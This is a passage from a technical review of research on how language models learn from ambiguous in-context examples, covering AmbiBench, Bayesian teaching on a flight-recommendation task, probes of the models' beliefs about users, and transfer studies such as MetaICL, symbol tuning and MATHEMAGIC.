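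The objection does show that a language model's probabilities can't be treated as exact Bayesian ones. It is weaker against the explanation of the AmbiBench result. In that test the model always sees the correct letters, never ones it generated, and a single sentence often excludes a rule completely, so approximate updating can still score well. The argument about training is also only about which predictions have the lowest loss, so it holds even if no network ever makes those predictions.

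### Ambiguous and clear examples in newer models

An ambiguous prompt is harder for a model to answer, even if similar prompts make good training data. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example. If a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, the right answer for the USA could be its capital or its largest city. If the prompt instead pairs Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only the largest city fits.

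They give more detail on the kind of country-and-sport test described earlier, and add a second task, naming a person associated with a company. For each task, they drew two, four or eight pairs from a pool of ten ambiguous pairs or a pool of ten "identifying" pairs, which point to a single relation. The queries came from the same test list in both cases, and only exact matches counted as correct. They tested a smaller and a larger version of Qwen.

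In the sports task, the larger model's accuracy with identifying pairs rose from 42% with two pairs to 54% with four and 60% with eight. With ambiguous pairs, it was 27% with two and four pairs and 20% with eight. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 18% to 56% with identifying pairs, but only from 12% to 16% with ambiguous ones. These results roughly match what the Bayesian calculation predicts.

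The results for companies fit the prediction less well. Identifying pairs still did better by 17 to 23 percentage points, but the gap didn't widen with more pairs for either model, and the larger model's accuracy fell with both kinds of pairs. The scoring may exaggerate the effect of ambiguity, since a model gets no credit for learning a reasonable but unintended relation from the examples. The ambiguous and identifying pools also contain different facts, so they may differ in other ways, such as how well known the pairs are. AmbiBench avoids this problem by using the same sentences under both rules.

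Tong and colleagues also tested whether examples can override a misleading instruction. They gave the larger model sums in which a multiplication sign stood for addition, so that 4 × 5 gave 9. With few examples, the sign strongly influenced the model's predictions, but its influence faded as the number of examples rose towards 50. When the signs were wrong in different ways across examples, their influence grew instead. Tong and colleagues prove that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, the influence of a consistent instruction shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, but only if the examples are enough to distinguish between the possible tasks. The 2^−(n+1) in the AmbiBench calculation is a simple case of this exponential decline.

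### Other explanations for davinci's improvement

The control rules out both familiarity with the format and the copying strategy in the table as explanations. Copying the letter of a matching sentence also works on control prompts, so the control model should have learned that strategy just as easily.

The control prompts may also have been too easy to change Davinci much during training. A model's weights change more when its predictions are worse, and once a model has seen one or two letters of a control prompt, the rest are easy to predict. If this is why the control training had little effect, other difficult prompts might have helped as much as ambiguous ones. Tamkin and colleagues don't report the training losses, which would have given some indication.

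Davinci may also have learned only that two features vary and that one of them predicts the letter, which would be enough to handle all three held-out pairs.

Finally, the finetuning may have brought out an ability that davinci already had, which seems likely to be at least part of the explanation. Small weight changes from 272 prompts aren't much for building a new skill, and the much smaller curie did better than davinci without any finetuning. But not just any practice with the format would bring out this ability, or the control would have worked too.

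One way to check this is to leave the weights unchanged and put a few solved episodes about other features at the start of the prompt. Genewein and colleagues used coin flips to show why this might not be enough. They trained networks on coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt the networks by adding a prefix to the input. A well-chosen prefix could prepare a network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but no prefix could fully prepare it for a coin that might be either a 20% or an 80% one, because strong evidence for one coin is evidence against the other. Changing the weights worked in that case. An AmbiBench episode is similar because the learner has to keep two specific options open. But a language model has seen far more varied data than coin flips, so a prefix might work better for it. The prefix should consist of ordinary text, since Genewein and colleagues found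 that optimized numerical prefixes could make even untrained networks predict well.

The remaining explanations also predict different results, and one set of experiments on a single current model could separate them:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with prompts in which both features vary | Finetune on the same episodes, with an instruction that names the feature | As much improvement as with ambiguous episodes |
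| Larger weight changes | Finetune on unambiguous prompts that are equally hard to predict | As much improvement as with ambiguous episodes |
| A lesson about choosing between two features | Test the finetuned model on sentences with three varying features | Accuracy levels off near 83% |
| A broader ability to weigh evidence | Same test with three features | Accuracy approaches 100% |
| An ability the model already had | Put solved episodes in the prompt, with no finetuning | Most of the improvement appears anyway |

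The 83% is the accuracy expected of a model that considers only two of the three features. Those two include the right one two-thirds of the time, and otherwise the model guesses correctly half the time. The first experiment only works with a model that follows instructions reliably. Davinci barely used the instructions, so its prompts would have remained ambiguous even with the feature named.

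## Training on a best guess instead of the right answer

In AmbiBench, the evidence nearly always makes the rule clear well before the end of a prompt, so a careful reader can be sure of the last letter. Evidence about what people want is rarely that good. Someone who has booked three flights may care mostly about price or mostly about arriving early, and a fourth booking may not show which. Anyone who trains a model on such cases has to decide whether the training data should give the flight the person chose or the flight an ideal reasoner would have guessed from the earlier bookings, even when that guess was wrong.

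In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on best guesses at users' choices became considerably better at predicting those choices than models trained on the choices themselves. The researchers call training on the guesses Bayesian teaching.

### A flight-booking task with hidden preferences

A simulated user asks the model for help picking flights, and the model has to work out what the user likes. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then confirms the recommendation or names the flight they prefer. The prompt includes an instruction not to reply that more information is needed, so the model has to guess.

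Each user is a set of four numbers, one per feature, and each number is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. For price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, 1 a strong preference for expensive ones and 0 indifference. That gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who is indifferent to everything. To compare flights, the program scales every feature from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the user's number for that feature and adds up the results. The user picks the flight with the highest total. All 624 users are equally common, so users who strongly prefer long, expensive flights with two stops appear as often as users who strongly dislike them.

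The ideal reasoner is an ordinary program called the Bayesian Assistant. It keeps a probability for each of the 624 users and updates it after every round:

P(user | all choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | user) × P(user | earlier choices)

Simulated users always follow their preferences, so the middle term is 1 if a given user would have made the latest choice and 0 if not. Since all users start out equally likely, the update simply removes every user who would have chosen differently. The assistant then averages the remaining users' preferences and recommends the flight with the highest total under those averaged preferences.

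Suppose there are only three possible users and the flights differ only in duration and price. In round one, Flight 1 is short and expensive (0.2 for duration, 0.8 for price), Flight 2 is long and cheap (0.8 and 0.1), and Flight 3 is in between (0.5 and 0.4). In round two, Flight 1 is long and cheap (0.9 and 0.2), Flight 2 is short and moderately priced (0.1 and 0.5), and Flight 3 is medium-length and expensive (0.5 and 0.9).

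| Possible user | Duration | Price | Choice in round one | Choice in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about price | 0 | −1 | Flight 2 | Flight 1 |
| Cares only about duration | −1 | 0 | Flight 1 | Flight 2 |
| Cares about price, and half as much about duration | −0.5 | −1 | Flight 2 | Flight 2 |

At the start, the average user's weights are −0.5 for duration and −0.67 for price. The three flights total −0.63, −0.47 and −0.52, so the assistant recommends Flight 2. The user confirms this, which rules out the user who cares only about duration and leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Their average weights are −0.25 for duration and −1 for price. In round two, the flights total −0.43, −0.53 and −1.03, so the assistant recommends Flight 1.

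If the user also cares about duration, that recommendation is wrong. The assistant could not have known this from the dialogue, because both remaining candidate users made the same choice in round one. The correction then leaves only one candidate, and the assistant makes no more mistakes.

The evidence from all 624 users is weaker. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without giving it feedback. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

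### How untrained models do

Most language models learned little from the five rounds. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after both the first and last rounds, while random guessing would give 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B improved the most, from 45% to 58%. Human participants who took the assistant's role went from 39% to 47%, although they worked with only 48 of the simulated users. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

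van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a post by two of the researchers, suggest that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. In the terms used here, that is a strong default which the user's choices fail to shift.

The researchers tried several ways to help Gemma without training it. They asked it to reason step by step, replaced times and prices with plain numbers, and extended the dialogue to 30 rounds. None of this made much difference. When they put the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences into the prompt, Gemma still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. So Gemma had trouble both working out what the user wanted and using that knowledge to choose among three flights.

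### Finetuning on guesses and on true choices

The researchers generated ten five-round dialogues for each of the 624 users, for a total of 6,240. In one version, the assistant's lines came from an "oracle" that had access to the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In the other, they came from the Bayesian Assistant, which had access only to the earlier rounds. The training loss counted only the assistant's lines. Training made one pass over the data in batches of 128 dialogues, so the weights changed only about 49 times. Using more dialogues brought no significant improvement.

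The table gives accuracy after the first round and after the last.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on the assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% → 81% | | |

Both kinds of training helped a lot, but training on guesses helped every model more than training on true choices. After one round, the models trained on guesses were within three points of the assistant. They fell behind later, by 5 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, so they mostly still lacked the ability to combine information from several rounds. The models trained on true choices were already behind after one round, and the gap grew.

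The result doesn't depend much on the details of the finetuning. Gemma reached 70% when the researchers updated only a small set of added weights, and 66% with a method that trains the model to prefer the assistant's guess over a random flight.

### Why a teacher that is often wrong teaches better

The Bayesian Assistant recommends the wrong flight about 40% of the time, averaged over the five rounds. Qiu and colleagues had still expected a model to learn better from its guesses than from the right answers, because imitating the guesses would train the model to stay uncertain and to update its beliefs. A more basic reason is that a model can predict the guesses from the dialogue but often can't predict the right answers.

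In the example with three users, the dialogues of the two users who care about price are identical until the second recommendation. The oracle then recommends Flight 1 to one and Flight 2 to the other, so a model trained on the oracle's dialogues learns from different answers to the same text. The Bayesian Assistant recommends Flight 1 to both users.

A model trained on enough true choices would still learn the right probability for each flight, by the argument about episodes in the previous section, and could then recommend the likeliest. But it would have to average over many similar dialogues. With only 6,240 dialogues and a huge number of possible flight combinations, close matches are rare. Suppose the evidence makes the three flights 50%, 30% and 20% likely. The true choice is the likeliest flight in only half of such cases, and even a perfect predictor of the true choices has an average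 loss of about 1.5 bits. The assistant has already done the averaging and picks the same flight whenever the evidence is the same, so a model trained on its guesses can reach zero loss.

Research on distillation, which means training one system to imitate another (the teacher), supports this account. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a teacher's probabilities are less noisy training targets than correct labels. In that work, the best teacher is the one whose estimates most closely match the true probabilities, which isn't necessarily the most accurate one. The Bayesian Assistant supplies a single guess without probabilities, but *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) argues that single labels can be enough if they follow the underlying probabilities in the right way, for instance by always naming the most likely answer.

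It also explains why training on true answers worked so well in AmbiBench. Whether a model trains on the true answer or the best guess matters only when the evidence leaves the answer uncertain, and in AmbiBench the correct last letter and the best guess were almost always the same.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether mistakes of any kind might help by keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. They changed the oracle so that it recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, about as often as the Bayesian Assistant is wrong. Gemma then reached only 45%, barely better than without training, which rules out the idea that any mistakes will do. The noise account also predicts this result, because the random mistakes were added to choices that were already hard to predict. If the user picks a flight with probability q, the changed oracle recommends it with probability 0.2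 + 0.4q. The likeliest flight stays the same, but its lead over the others shrinks to 40% of what it was. The advantage of training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses also doesn't depend on a perfectly matched prior, since guesses from assistants with skewed priors worked too.

The two sets of dialogues also differ in whether they contain corrections. The oracle is never wrong, so a model trained on its dialogues never sees a user correct a recommendation, yet in the test it makes many mistakes and has to learn from corrections. The models trained on guesses have seen many corrections. The oracle with random mistakes doesn't show whether this difference matters, because its dialogues contain corrections but its recommendations are also much noisier. A better control would give both models the Bayesian Assistant's dialogues, including the mistakes and corrections, and train them only on the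 last round, one on the guess and the other on the true choice. Qiu and colleagues don't report such a control, so some of the advantage of training on guesses may come from practice with corrections.

Results on another set of puzzles also suggest that predictability matters. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate Bayesian programs that ask questions before they decide. In one puzzle, the program has to work out three hidden logic circuits by testing 18 of their 24 possible outputs. An exact Bayesian program and an approximate one both solved every puzzle. When the model imitated only their questions and answers, it solved 64% of puzzles after learning from the exact program and 92% after learning from the approximate one. The researchers suspect that the exact program was harder to imitate because it often chose at random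 among several equally good questions. They trained only one model per condition, so chance may account for part of the gap.

### Hotels, shopping and real people

Qiu and colleagues then tested the flight-trained models on new tasks. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance to the centre, price, rating and amenities as its four features. The shopping task uses real products from 100 categories, and each product has a title and a long description. It is hard to build a Bayesian Assistant for shopping because nobody has a complete list of the preferences a shopper could have, such as wanting a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The researchers therefore finetuned models on the shopping task itself for comparison.

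| Model and task | Untrained | Trained on true flight choices | Trained on flight guesses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (assistant) |
| Llama, hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% (assistant) |
| Qwen, hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% (assistant) |
| Gemma, shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (trained on shopping) |
| Llama, shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% (trained on shopping) |
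| Qwen, shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% (trained on shopping) |

All figures are for the last round. Training on guesses improved Gemma by 39 points on flights, 29 on hotels and 19 on shopping. It again worked better than training on the true choices, though for Qwen the difference on shopping is small enough to be due to chance.

On the shopping task, the flight-trained versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen started 13 to 17 points below the versions trained on shopping, but gained at least as much from further rounds. Gemma trained on flight guesses, for example, improved from 59% to 73% between the first and last rounds, while Gemma trained on shopping improved from 76% to 84%. This would make sense if training on flights taught the models to learn from a user's choices, and they lacked only knowledge of how these shoppers judge products. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that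 starts at 76% has less room to improve.

Results with real people were more mixed. The researchers asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose flights. The choices matched the stated preferences only about 60% of the time, so no assistant could predict them very well. The untrained models did well from the first round, because most people want cheap flights, but they didn't improve over later rounds. The finetuned models did improve. Those trained on guesses always beat those trained on true choices, but they beat the untrained models only in some model families.

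The models trained on guesses also beat the Bayesian Assistant they had learned from. The assistant rules out every candidate user who wouldn't have made a given choice, so a single careless choice eliminates the right candidate for good. In a test with simulated users, Gemma trained on guesses did better than the assistant when users chose a worse flight 10% to 60% of the time. Gemma can't have copied the assistant's elimination rule exactly, and that was an advantage with real users.

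### Whether the trained models hold beliefs about the user

A model could recommend the right flights without estimating anyone's preferences, for example by choosing whichever flight looks most like the user's earlier picks. Qiu and colleagues checked this by asking the models questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and working out which flight followed from the answers. For Gemma trained on guesses, the answers led to the right flight 72% of the time, close to the 76% for its direct recommendations. For Qwen, the figure was only 36%, no better than before training, even though its direct recommendations were right 68% of the time. Qwen often recommended the right flight without being able to describe the user's preferences accurately, like the models that did well on AmbiBench without being able to name the category.

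Tsvilodub and colleagues looked inside the same finetuned models, mainly Gemma. They set out four increasingly demanding requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision maker. The model should behave like one, represent the right beliefs about the user, use those beliefs in its recommendation, and use the right calculation to get from the beliefs to the recommendation.

| Requirement | Measure | Trained on guesses | Trained on true choices |
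|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves like a Bayesian | Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Represents the right beliefs | Distance between decoded beliefs and the assistant's (0 is a perfect match) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Uses those beliefs | Correct response to an edited belief (a model that never responds scores 50%) | 77% | 52% |
| Calculates the choice correctly | Agreement gained if the assistant's formula takes over this step | 2 points | 9 points |

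Shuffling the earlier rounds did not change how good either model's recommendations were, as Bayes' rule requires. When the model trained on guesses disagreed with the assistant, it tended to pick the assistant's second choice, while the other model's errors were more evenly spread. The uncertainty of the model trained on guesses also followed the assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other model.

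Both models seemed more decisive than the assistant, giving their chosen flight an average probability of 72% to 74%, compared with the assistant's 46%. This gap is less worrying than it looks because the 46% comes from a formula that converts the flights' totals into probabilities on an arbitrary scale. The assistant's recommendation was right 81% of the time at that stage, so a well-calibrated confidence would be much higher than 46%.

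#### Reading and editing the beliefs

To look for beliefs, the researchers used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted on many examples, that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. Here it estimated the assistant's probability for each possible strength of preference, such as a strong preference for cheap flights. Gemma processes text through 42 layers in sequence. In both finetuned models, these probabilities became readable in layers 15 to 25, and the probes were more accurate in the model trained on guesses. In the model before finetuning, the probes did no better than assuming that every strength of preference was equally likely, which scores about 0.66 on the distance in the table.

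A model may contain information that it doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the beliefs. For a preference such as "wants short flights", they averaged the model's internal activity over the 500 dialogues in which the assistant believed this most strongly. Just after the fourth round of a new dialogue, they blended the model's activity equally with this average. If the model uses the belief, its next recommendation should change exactly when the assistant's would under the new belief. The model trained on guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, while the model trained on true choices was close to 50%, the score of a model that never responds. Adding random activity of the same strength changed almost nothing.

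The edit had to be large to work, covering eight layers and 33 tokens. Edits to a single layer or a few tokens changed far fewer recommendations, so the belief is apparently spread over much of the network. In the later layers, the probes could still read the belief, but edits no longer affected the recommendation, probably because the model had already used the belief. The comparison between the two models calls for some caution because the researchers chose the size and location of the edit to suit the model trained on guesses. A different edit might have worked better on the other model.

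They also tried to find out how the model forms its belief. The formula given earlier updates after each round, but a model could get the same result by weighing all the rounds together at the end. The researchers forced the model to use one method or the other by blocking parts of the flow of information between rounds. Its agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 68% when it had to weigh everything at the end, and to 56% when it had to update round by round. So its usual method seems closer to weighing everything at the end, but neither describes it well.

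#### Swapping beliefs between the models

If the two models differ only in the quality of their beliefs, giving one model's beliefs to the other should make them perform equally well. The researchers put the averaged activity from the model trained on guesses into the model trained on true choices, and the second model's correct responses rose from 52% to 61%. When they instead put the averaged activity from the model trained on true choices into the model trained on guesses, the latter's correct responses fell from 77% to 61%. They conclude that the model trained on guesses has better beliefs and also makes better use of them.

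That is plausible, but the two models were finetuned separately and may encode the same belief slightly differently. This mismatch, rather than worse beliefs, could explain part of the drop from 77% to 61%.

The last test in the table avoids the problem. The researchers read each model's beliefs with the probes and let the Bayesian Assistant's formula choose the flight. For the model trained on guesses, this raised agreement with the assistant by only 2 points, so the model was already making nearly full use of the beliefs the probes could read. For the model trained on true choices, it raised agreement by 9 points, to 78%, so that model had learned more about the user than its recommendations showed.

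*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in seven open models that had no such finetuning. Larger models were better at inferring from a user's ratings what type of film viewer the user was, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of how the user would rate another film. Training on guesses seems to help models use what they have inferred to make predictions.

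### A strategy or an output pattern

For Gemma, the evidence favours a learned strategy. The model improves on products that share almost no wording with the flight dialogues, it contains estimates of the user's preferences, and changing those estimates changes its recommendations in roughly the right way. Memorizing a pattern of outputs would not explain these results. Tsvilodub and colleagues still count the last two requirements as only partly met, because edits to the estimates often failed and nobody has traced how the model combines the estimates with the three flights.

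The evidence is weaker for the other models. The same edits had a smaller effect on Llama, and on Qwen they worked hardly better than chance. Letting the assistant's formula choose the flight also helped Qwen about as much after training on guesses (7 points) as after training on true choices (6 points). Yet Qwen trained on guesses improved by 23 points on hotels and 26 on shopping. Either Qwen stores beliefs in a form that these methods miss, or a model can transfer to new products without the mechanism found in Gemma. The internal tests also used only flights, so it is unknown whether even Gemma uses the same beliefs when it recommends other products.

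It is unclear how general the strategy is. Li and colleagues trained their model on two of three puzzles at a time (the hidden circuits, a film recommendation task and a word-guessing game) and tested it on the third. It solved both puzzles it had trained on, but on the third it did no better than the untrained model, and in one case worse. Their puzzles differ in what is hidden, what the model may ask and what it must decide. By contrast, the flight, hotel and shopping tasks all require the model to choose one of three options after seeing which ones the same person chose before. Gemma may therefore have learned a good method for inferring taste from choices, which is much narrower than a general ability to reason from evidence.

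## How far the improvement carries over to new tasks

The features held out in AmbiBench were similar to the training features, and hotels are similar to flights. Other researchers have trained models on dozens of tasks and tested them on tasks with new subjects, new formats or new kinds of answer. Although most of them weren't studying ambiguity, their training prompts resemble ambiguous episodes because each contains several solved examples that help a model work out what to do with the next case.

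### New tasks, new subjects and new formats

Two groups tried this in 2021, a year before AmbiBench. In *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues finetuned small models on prompts that combine an instruction, a few solved examples and a new case. One of their collections has 204 yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a comment is positive. They tested on 73 of these and kept similar tasks out of the training data. Their score is the percent chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 50. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-2 Large scored 58.3 before finetuning and 69.8 after.

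Most of that gain had little to do with the examples. When the researchers trained and tested GPT-2 Large on instructions alone, it scored 66.3, so the examples added only 3.5 points, compared with 7.3 before finetuning. The training seems to have mainly taught the model to answer yes/no questions.

Their other collection is closer to AmbiBench. It has about 12,000 facts covering 29 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. The researchers trained on about three-quarters of the relations at a time and tested on the rest. In one version they left out the instruction, so the model had to infer the relation from the examples. In that version, BERT-Large, a model with 340 million parameters, picked the right answer from 21,000 words 12.5% of the time before training and 22.9% after. Across the whole collection, training also reduced the variance that comes from reordering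 the examples by 68%.

In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) left out instructions in nearly all their experiments. They trained GPT-2 Large on prompts that each contained 16 solved examples from one dataset and a 17th for the model to answer. They also trained a reversed version that predicts the text from the label. It classifies a new text by picking the label that makes the text most probable. The table gives average scores before and after training.

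| Test tasks | Training tasks | Ordinary version | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Other classification tasks | 37.4 → 43.4 | 46.3 → 50.7 |
| Classification | No classification | 37.4 → 38.1 | 46.3 → 50.6 |
| Question answering | Other question answering | 40.1 → 46.0 | 40.8 → 44.9 |
| Question answering | No question answering | 40.1 → 38.5 | 40.8 → 41.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | No tasks of this kind | 34.0 → 49.0 | 39.9 → 54.6 |
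| Whether two sentences mean the same | No tasks of this kind | 33.7 → 33.1 | 45.4 → 52.2 |

The first four rows compare familiar and unfamiliar formats directly. The ordinary version gained about six points when the format was familiar and almost nothing when it wasn't. The reversed version kept its full gain on classification but lost most of it on question answering. The last two rows don't fit a simple pattern, and they are based on only eight and four test tasks, respectively.

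The improvement carried over more easily to new subjects. In the main test, the researchers trained on 61 large datasets and tested on 26 small ones. The reversed version improved by 6 points overall, and by 8 on test tasks about subjects absent from training, such as medicine and finance. The examples also mattered much more than they had in the yes/no tasks. Training on the same datasets without examples in the prompts gave a score of 38.8, compared with 49.1 with them. This is consistent with the idea that a model learns to use examples mainly when nothing else in the prompt identifies the task.

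### Labels without meaning

Labels can reveal the task even without an instruction. If a prompt pairs film reviews with "positive" and "negative", a model can classify the next review without learning anything from the examples. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, replaced such labels with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters. A review might be labelled "foo" in one prompt and "7421" in another, so the model has to learn what each label means from the examples. The labels X and Y in AmbiBench are also arbitrary, but Wei and colleagues didn't control which features of the text were competing explanations for the labels.

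Symbol tuning used 22 classification datasets and about 30,000 arbitrary labels, with 2 to 10 examples per label in each prompt. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM. The table shows their accuracy on eleven new datasets before and after symbol tuning. Random guessing gives 42.4% accuracy.

| Parameters | Instruction and meaningful labels | Instruction, arbitrary labels | No instruction, arbitrary labels |
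|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

The gains are largest where the model has to rely on the examples, as the researchers had expected. But finetuning also made the smallest model worse on ordinary prompts. It may have learned to treat every label as arbitrary, including labels whose meaning would have helped.

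Wei and colleagues also tested the models on a task much less like the training data. Each prompt gave four pairs of number lists, and the model had to work out what turned the first list in each pair into the second, such as removing the last element. The training data contained only classification of ordinary text, with no algorithms and no lists to write out. Accuracy still rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model, 11.1 for the middle one and 3.6 for the largest. This is probably the best evidence that training on unclear classification prompts can improve how models use examples more generally.

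Swapped labels, such as "negative" for positive reviews, were harder for the models than arbitrary ones, because the models had to ignore a label's usual meaning as well as learn a new one. The instruction-trained models kept to the usual meanings and did far worse than chance. Symbol tuning raised their accuracy by 26 to 34 points, but on average that only brought them to about the level of guessing.

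### Tasks with no single right answer

In these classification tasks, every case has one correct answer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on tasks where answers vary, such as predicting one person's survey responses or numbers drawn at random from a hidden distribution. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources and kept some sources for testing only. They trained for one pass over about 38,800 sequences, each with a task description and a series of outputs. Every output counted towards the loss, so the model had to predict the first output from the description alone and could use earlier outputs to predict the rest.

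The researchers compared each finetuned model with two existing versions of the same model, one that was only pretrained and one that its developer had trained to follow instructions. Across three model families, the instruction-trained version was less accurate than the pretrained one in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. It lost almost no accuracy on questions that test general ability. So instruction training can make a model worse at adjusting to a particular person even when it improves the model's ability to find the right answer.

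Spectrum Tuning largely avoided this problem, but compared with plain pretraining, it mostly improved the probabilities the models gave to answers rather than their accuracy. On new multiple-choice tasks, it lowered the loss in 14 of 15 comparisons but raised accuracy in only 3 and lowered it in 2. The main exception was the number game, a psychology task in which people judge which numbers belong with a few examples. Accuracy on it rose from 64.3% to 70.2% for Gemma and from 62.5% to 69.1% for Llama. On a multiple-choice task about flights, however, Llama's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 33.4%.

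A tenth of the training sequences brought most of the improvement in that loss, and the same number of sequences from tasks with single correct answers did just as well. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the models getting used to the layout. The varied data did matter for matching the spread of answers in a population. Models finetuned on the full training set did this better than models that were only pretrained, while finetuning on the sequences with single correct answers made models worse at it.

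Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied training that never requires a model to adjust. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individual freedom versus group loyalty, and finetuned models to choose the same side every time. As training went on, the models became worse at answering from the other side, even when the prompt described that side and asked for it. The loss carried over to questions about work and family, which were kept out of training, and eventually to answers in the models' own words.

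In most of these failures, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested side. Finetuning it only on the question "which of these answers expresses this view?" restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the new default in place. Both learning to use the prompt and learning to ignore it seem to transfer.

Reinforcement learning may extend this kind of transfer. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained a model to learn from its own attempts within a prompt, instead of from solved examples. In environments it had not seen in training, the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and did better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

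### Arithmetic rules that mostly did not transfer

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) report a much less encouraging result in *MATHEMAGIC*. They took simple sums from school maths problems and changed the arithmetic according to nine hidden rules. One rule negates every result, so 123 + 10 gives −133. Another swaps two digits wherever they occur, and a third gives the remainder after dividing by some number. The model sees several solved sums and must answer a new one.

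The prompts work much like ambiguous episodes. With a single example, GPT-5's answers often followed a different rule that fit the example equally well. Counting these answers as correct raised its accuracy by 59 points. With about eight examples, most of this ambiguity was gone.

The researchers finetuned the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 7B on 2,500 sets of eight examples per rule, making five passes over the data. They trained some models on all nine rules, some on a single rule, and some on eight rules with the ninth held out. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between these models and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the developer's instruction-trained version.

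| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All nine rules | New sums, same rules | Negation +55.1, rotating digits −14.3, swapping digits −21.4 |
| One rule | The other eight rules | Worse on all of them |
| Eight rules | The ninth rule | Negation +31.3, remainders +0.4, swapping digits −25.5 |

Negation was the only held-out rule with a clear gain. It takes one step and has no hidden setting to work out, whereas for the other two rules in the bottom row the model must work out which digits to swap or which number to divide by. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that finetuning taught the model superficial patterns rather than a general skill at finding rules. That fits the top row, since a model that can't apply a trained rule to new sums has learned little that would help with a new rule.

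The comparison is flawed, though, because the finetuned model started from the pretrained version, while the baseline had all of the developer's instruction training. Some of the 25.5-point loss on swapping digits may come from that missing training rather than from any harm done by the eight rules. Comparing the pretrained model before and after finetuning would have separated the two effects. Scores for rotating digits are also hard to interpret because 65% of those sums have the same answer as in ordinary arithmetic, so a model that ignores the rule can still score well.

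Even so, a model trained on eight rules gained little on most new rules after seeing 20,000 sets of examples, more than 70 times the number of prompts in AmbiBench. One likely reason is that davinci only had to connect a letter with something it already recognized, such as being outdoors, while Qwen had to find an unfamiliar procedure, carry it out, and suppress the ordinary answer. Another of the researchers' tests, without finetuning, shows how much having to suppress the ordinary answer matters. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct got 57.8% right when a letter stood for an operation, as in "5 A 4", but 16.5% when a familiar sign stood for a different operation. The same pattern appeared with arbitrary and swapped labels.

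Newer models are also inconsistent at finding rules. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this with text games and found that methods meant to encourage rule-finding helped with rules about attributes but did not reliably help with rules about procedures.

Including the reasoning in the training data may help the improvement carry over. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, finetuned two 8-billion-parameter models on worked solutions by larger models. One of their training sets had 4,300 problems about continuing a number sequence, with about five solutions each. Training on abstract problems improved performance by up to 14.6 points on realistic tasks in ordinary language, such as detective stories and everyday explanations. But the kind of problem made little difference. In the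 best setting for Qwen3 8B, average accuracy on the realistic tasks was 69.5% after training on number sequences, 70.1% after deduction and 69.3% after working backwards from a conclusion. Most of the benefit probably came from practice in careful reasoning generally, rather than in learning rules from examples.

### What narrow finetuning brings out

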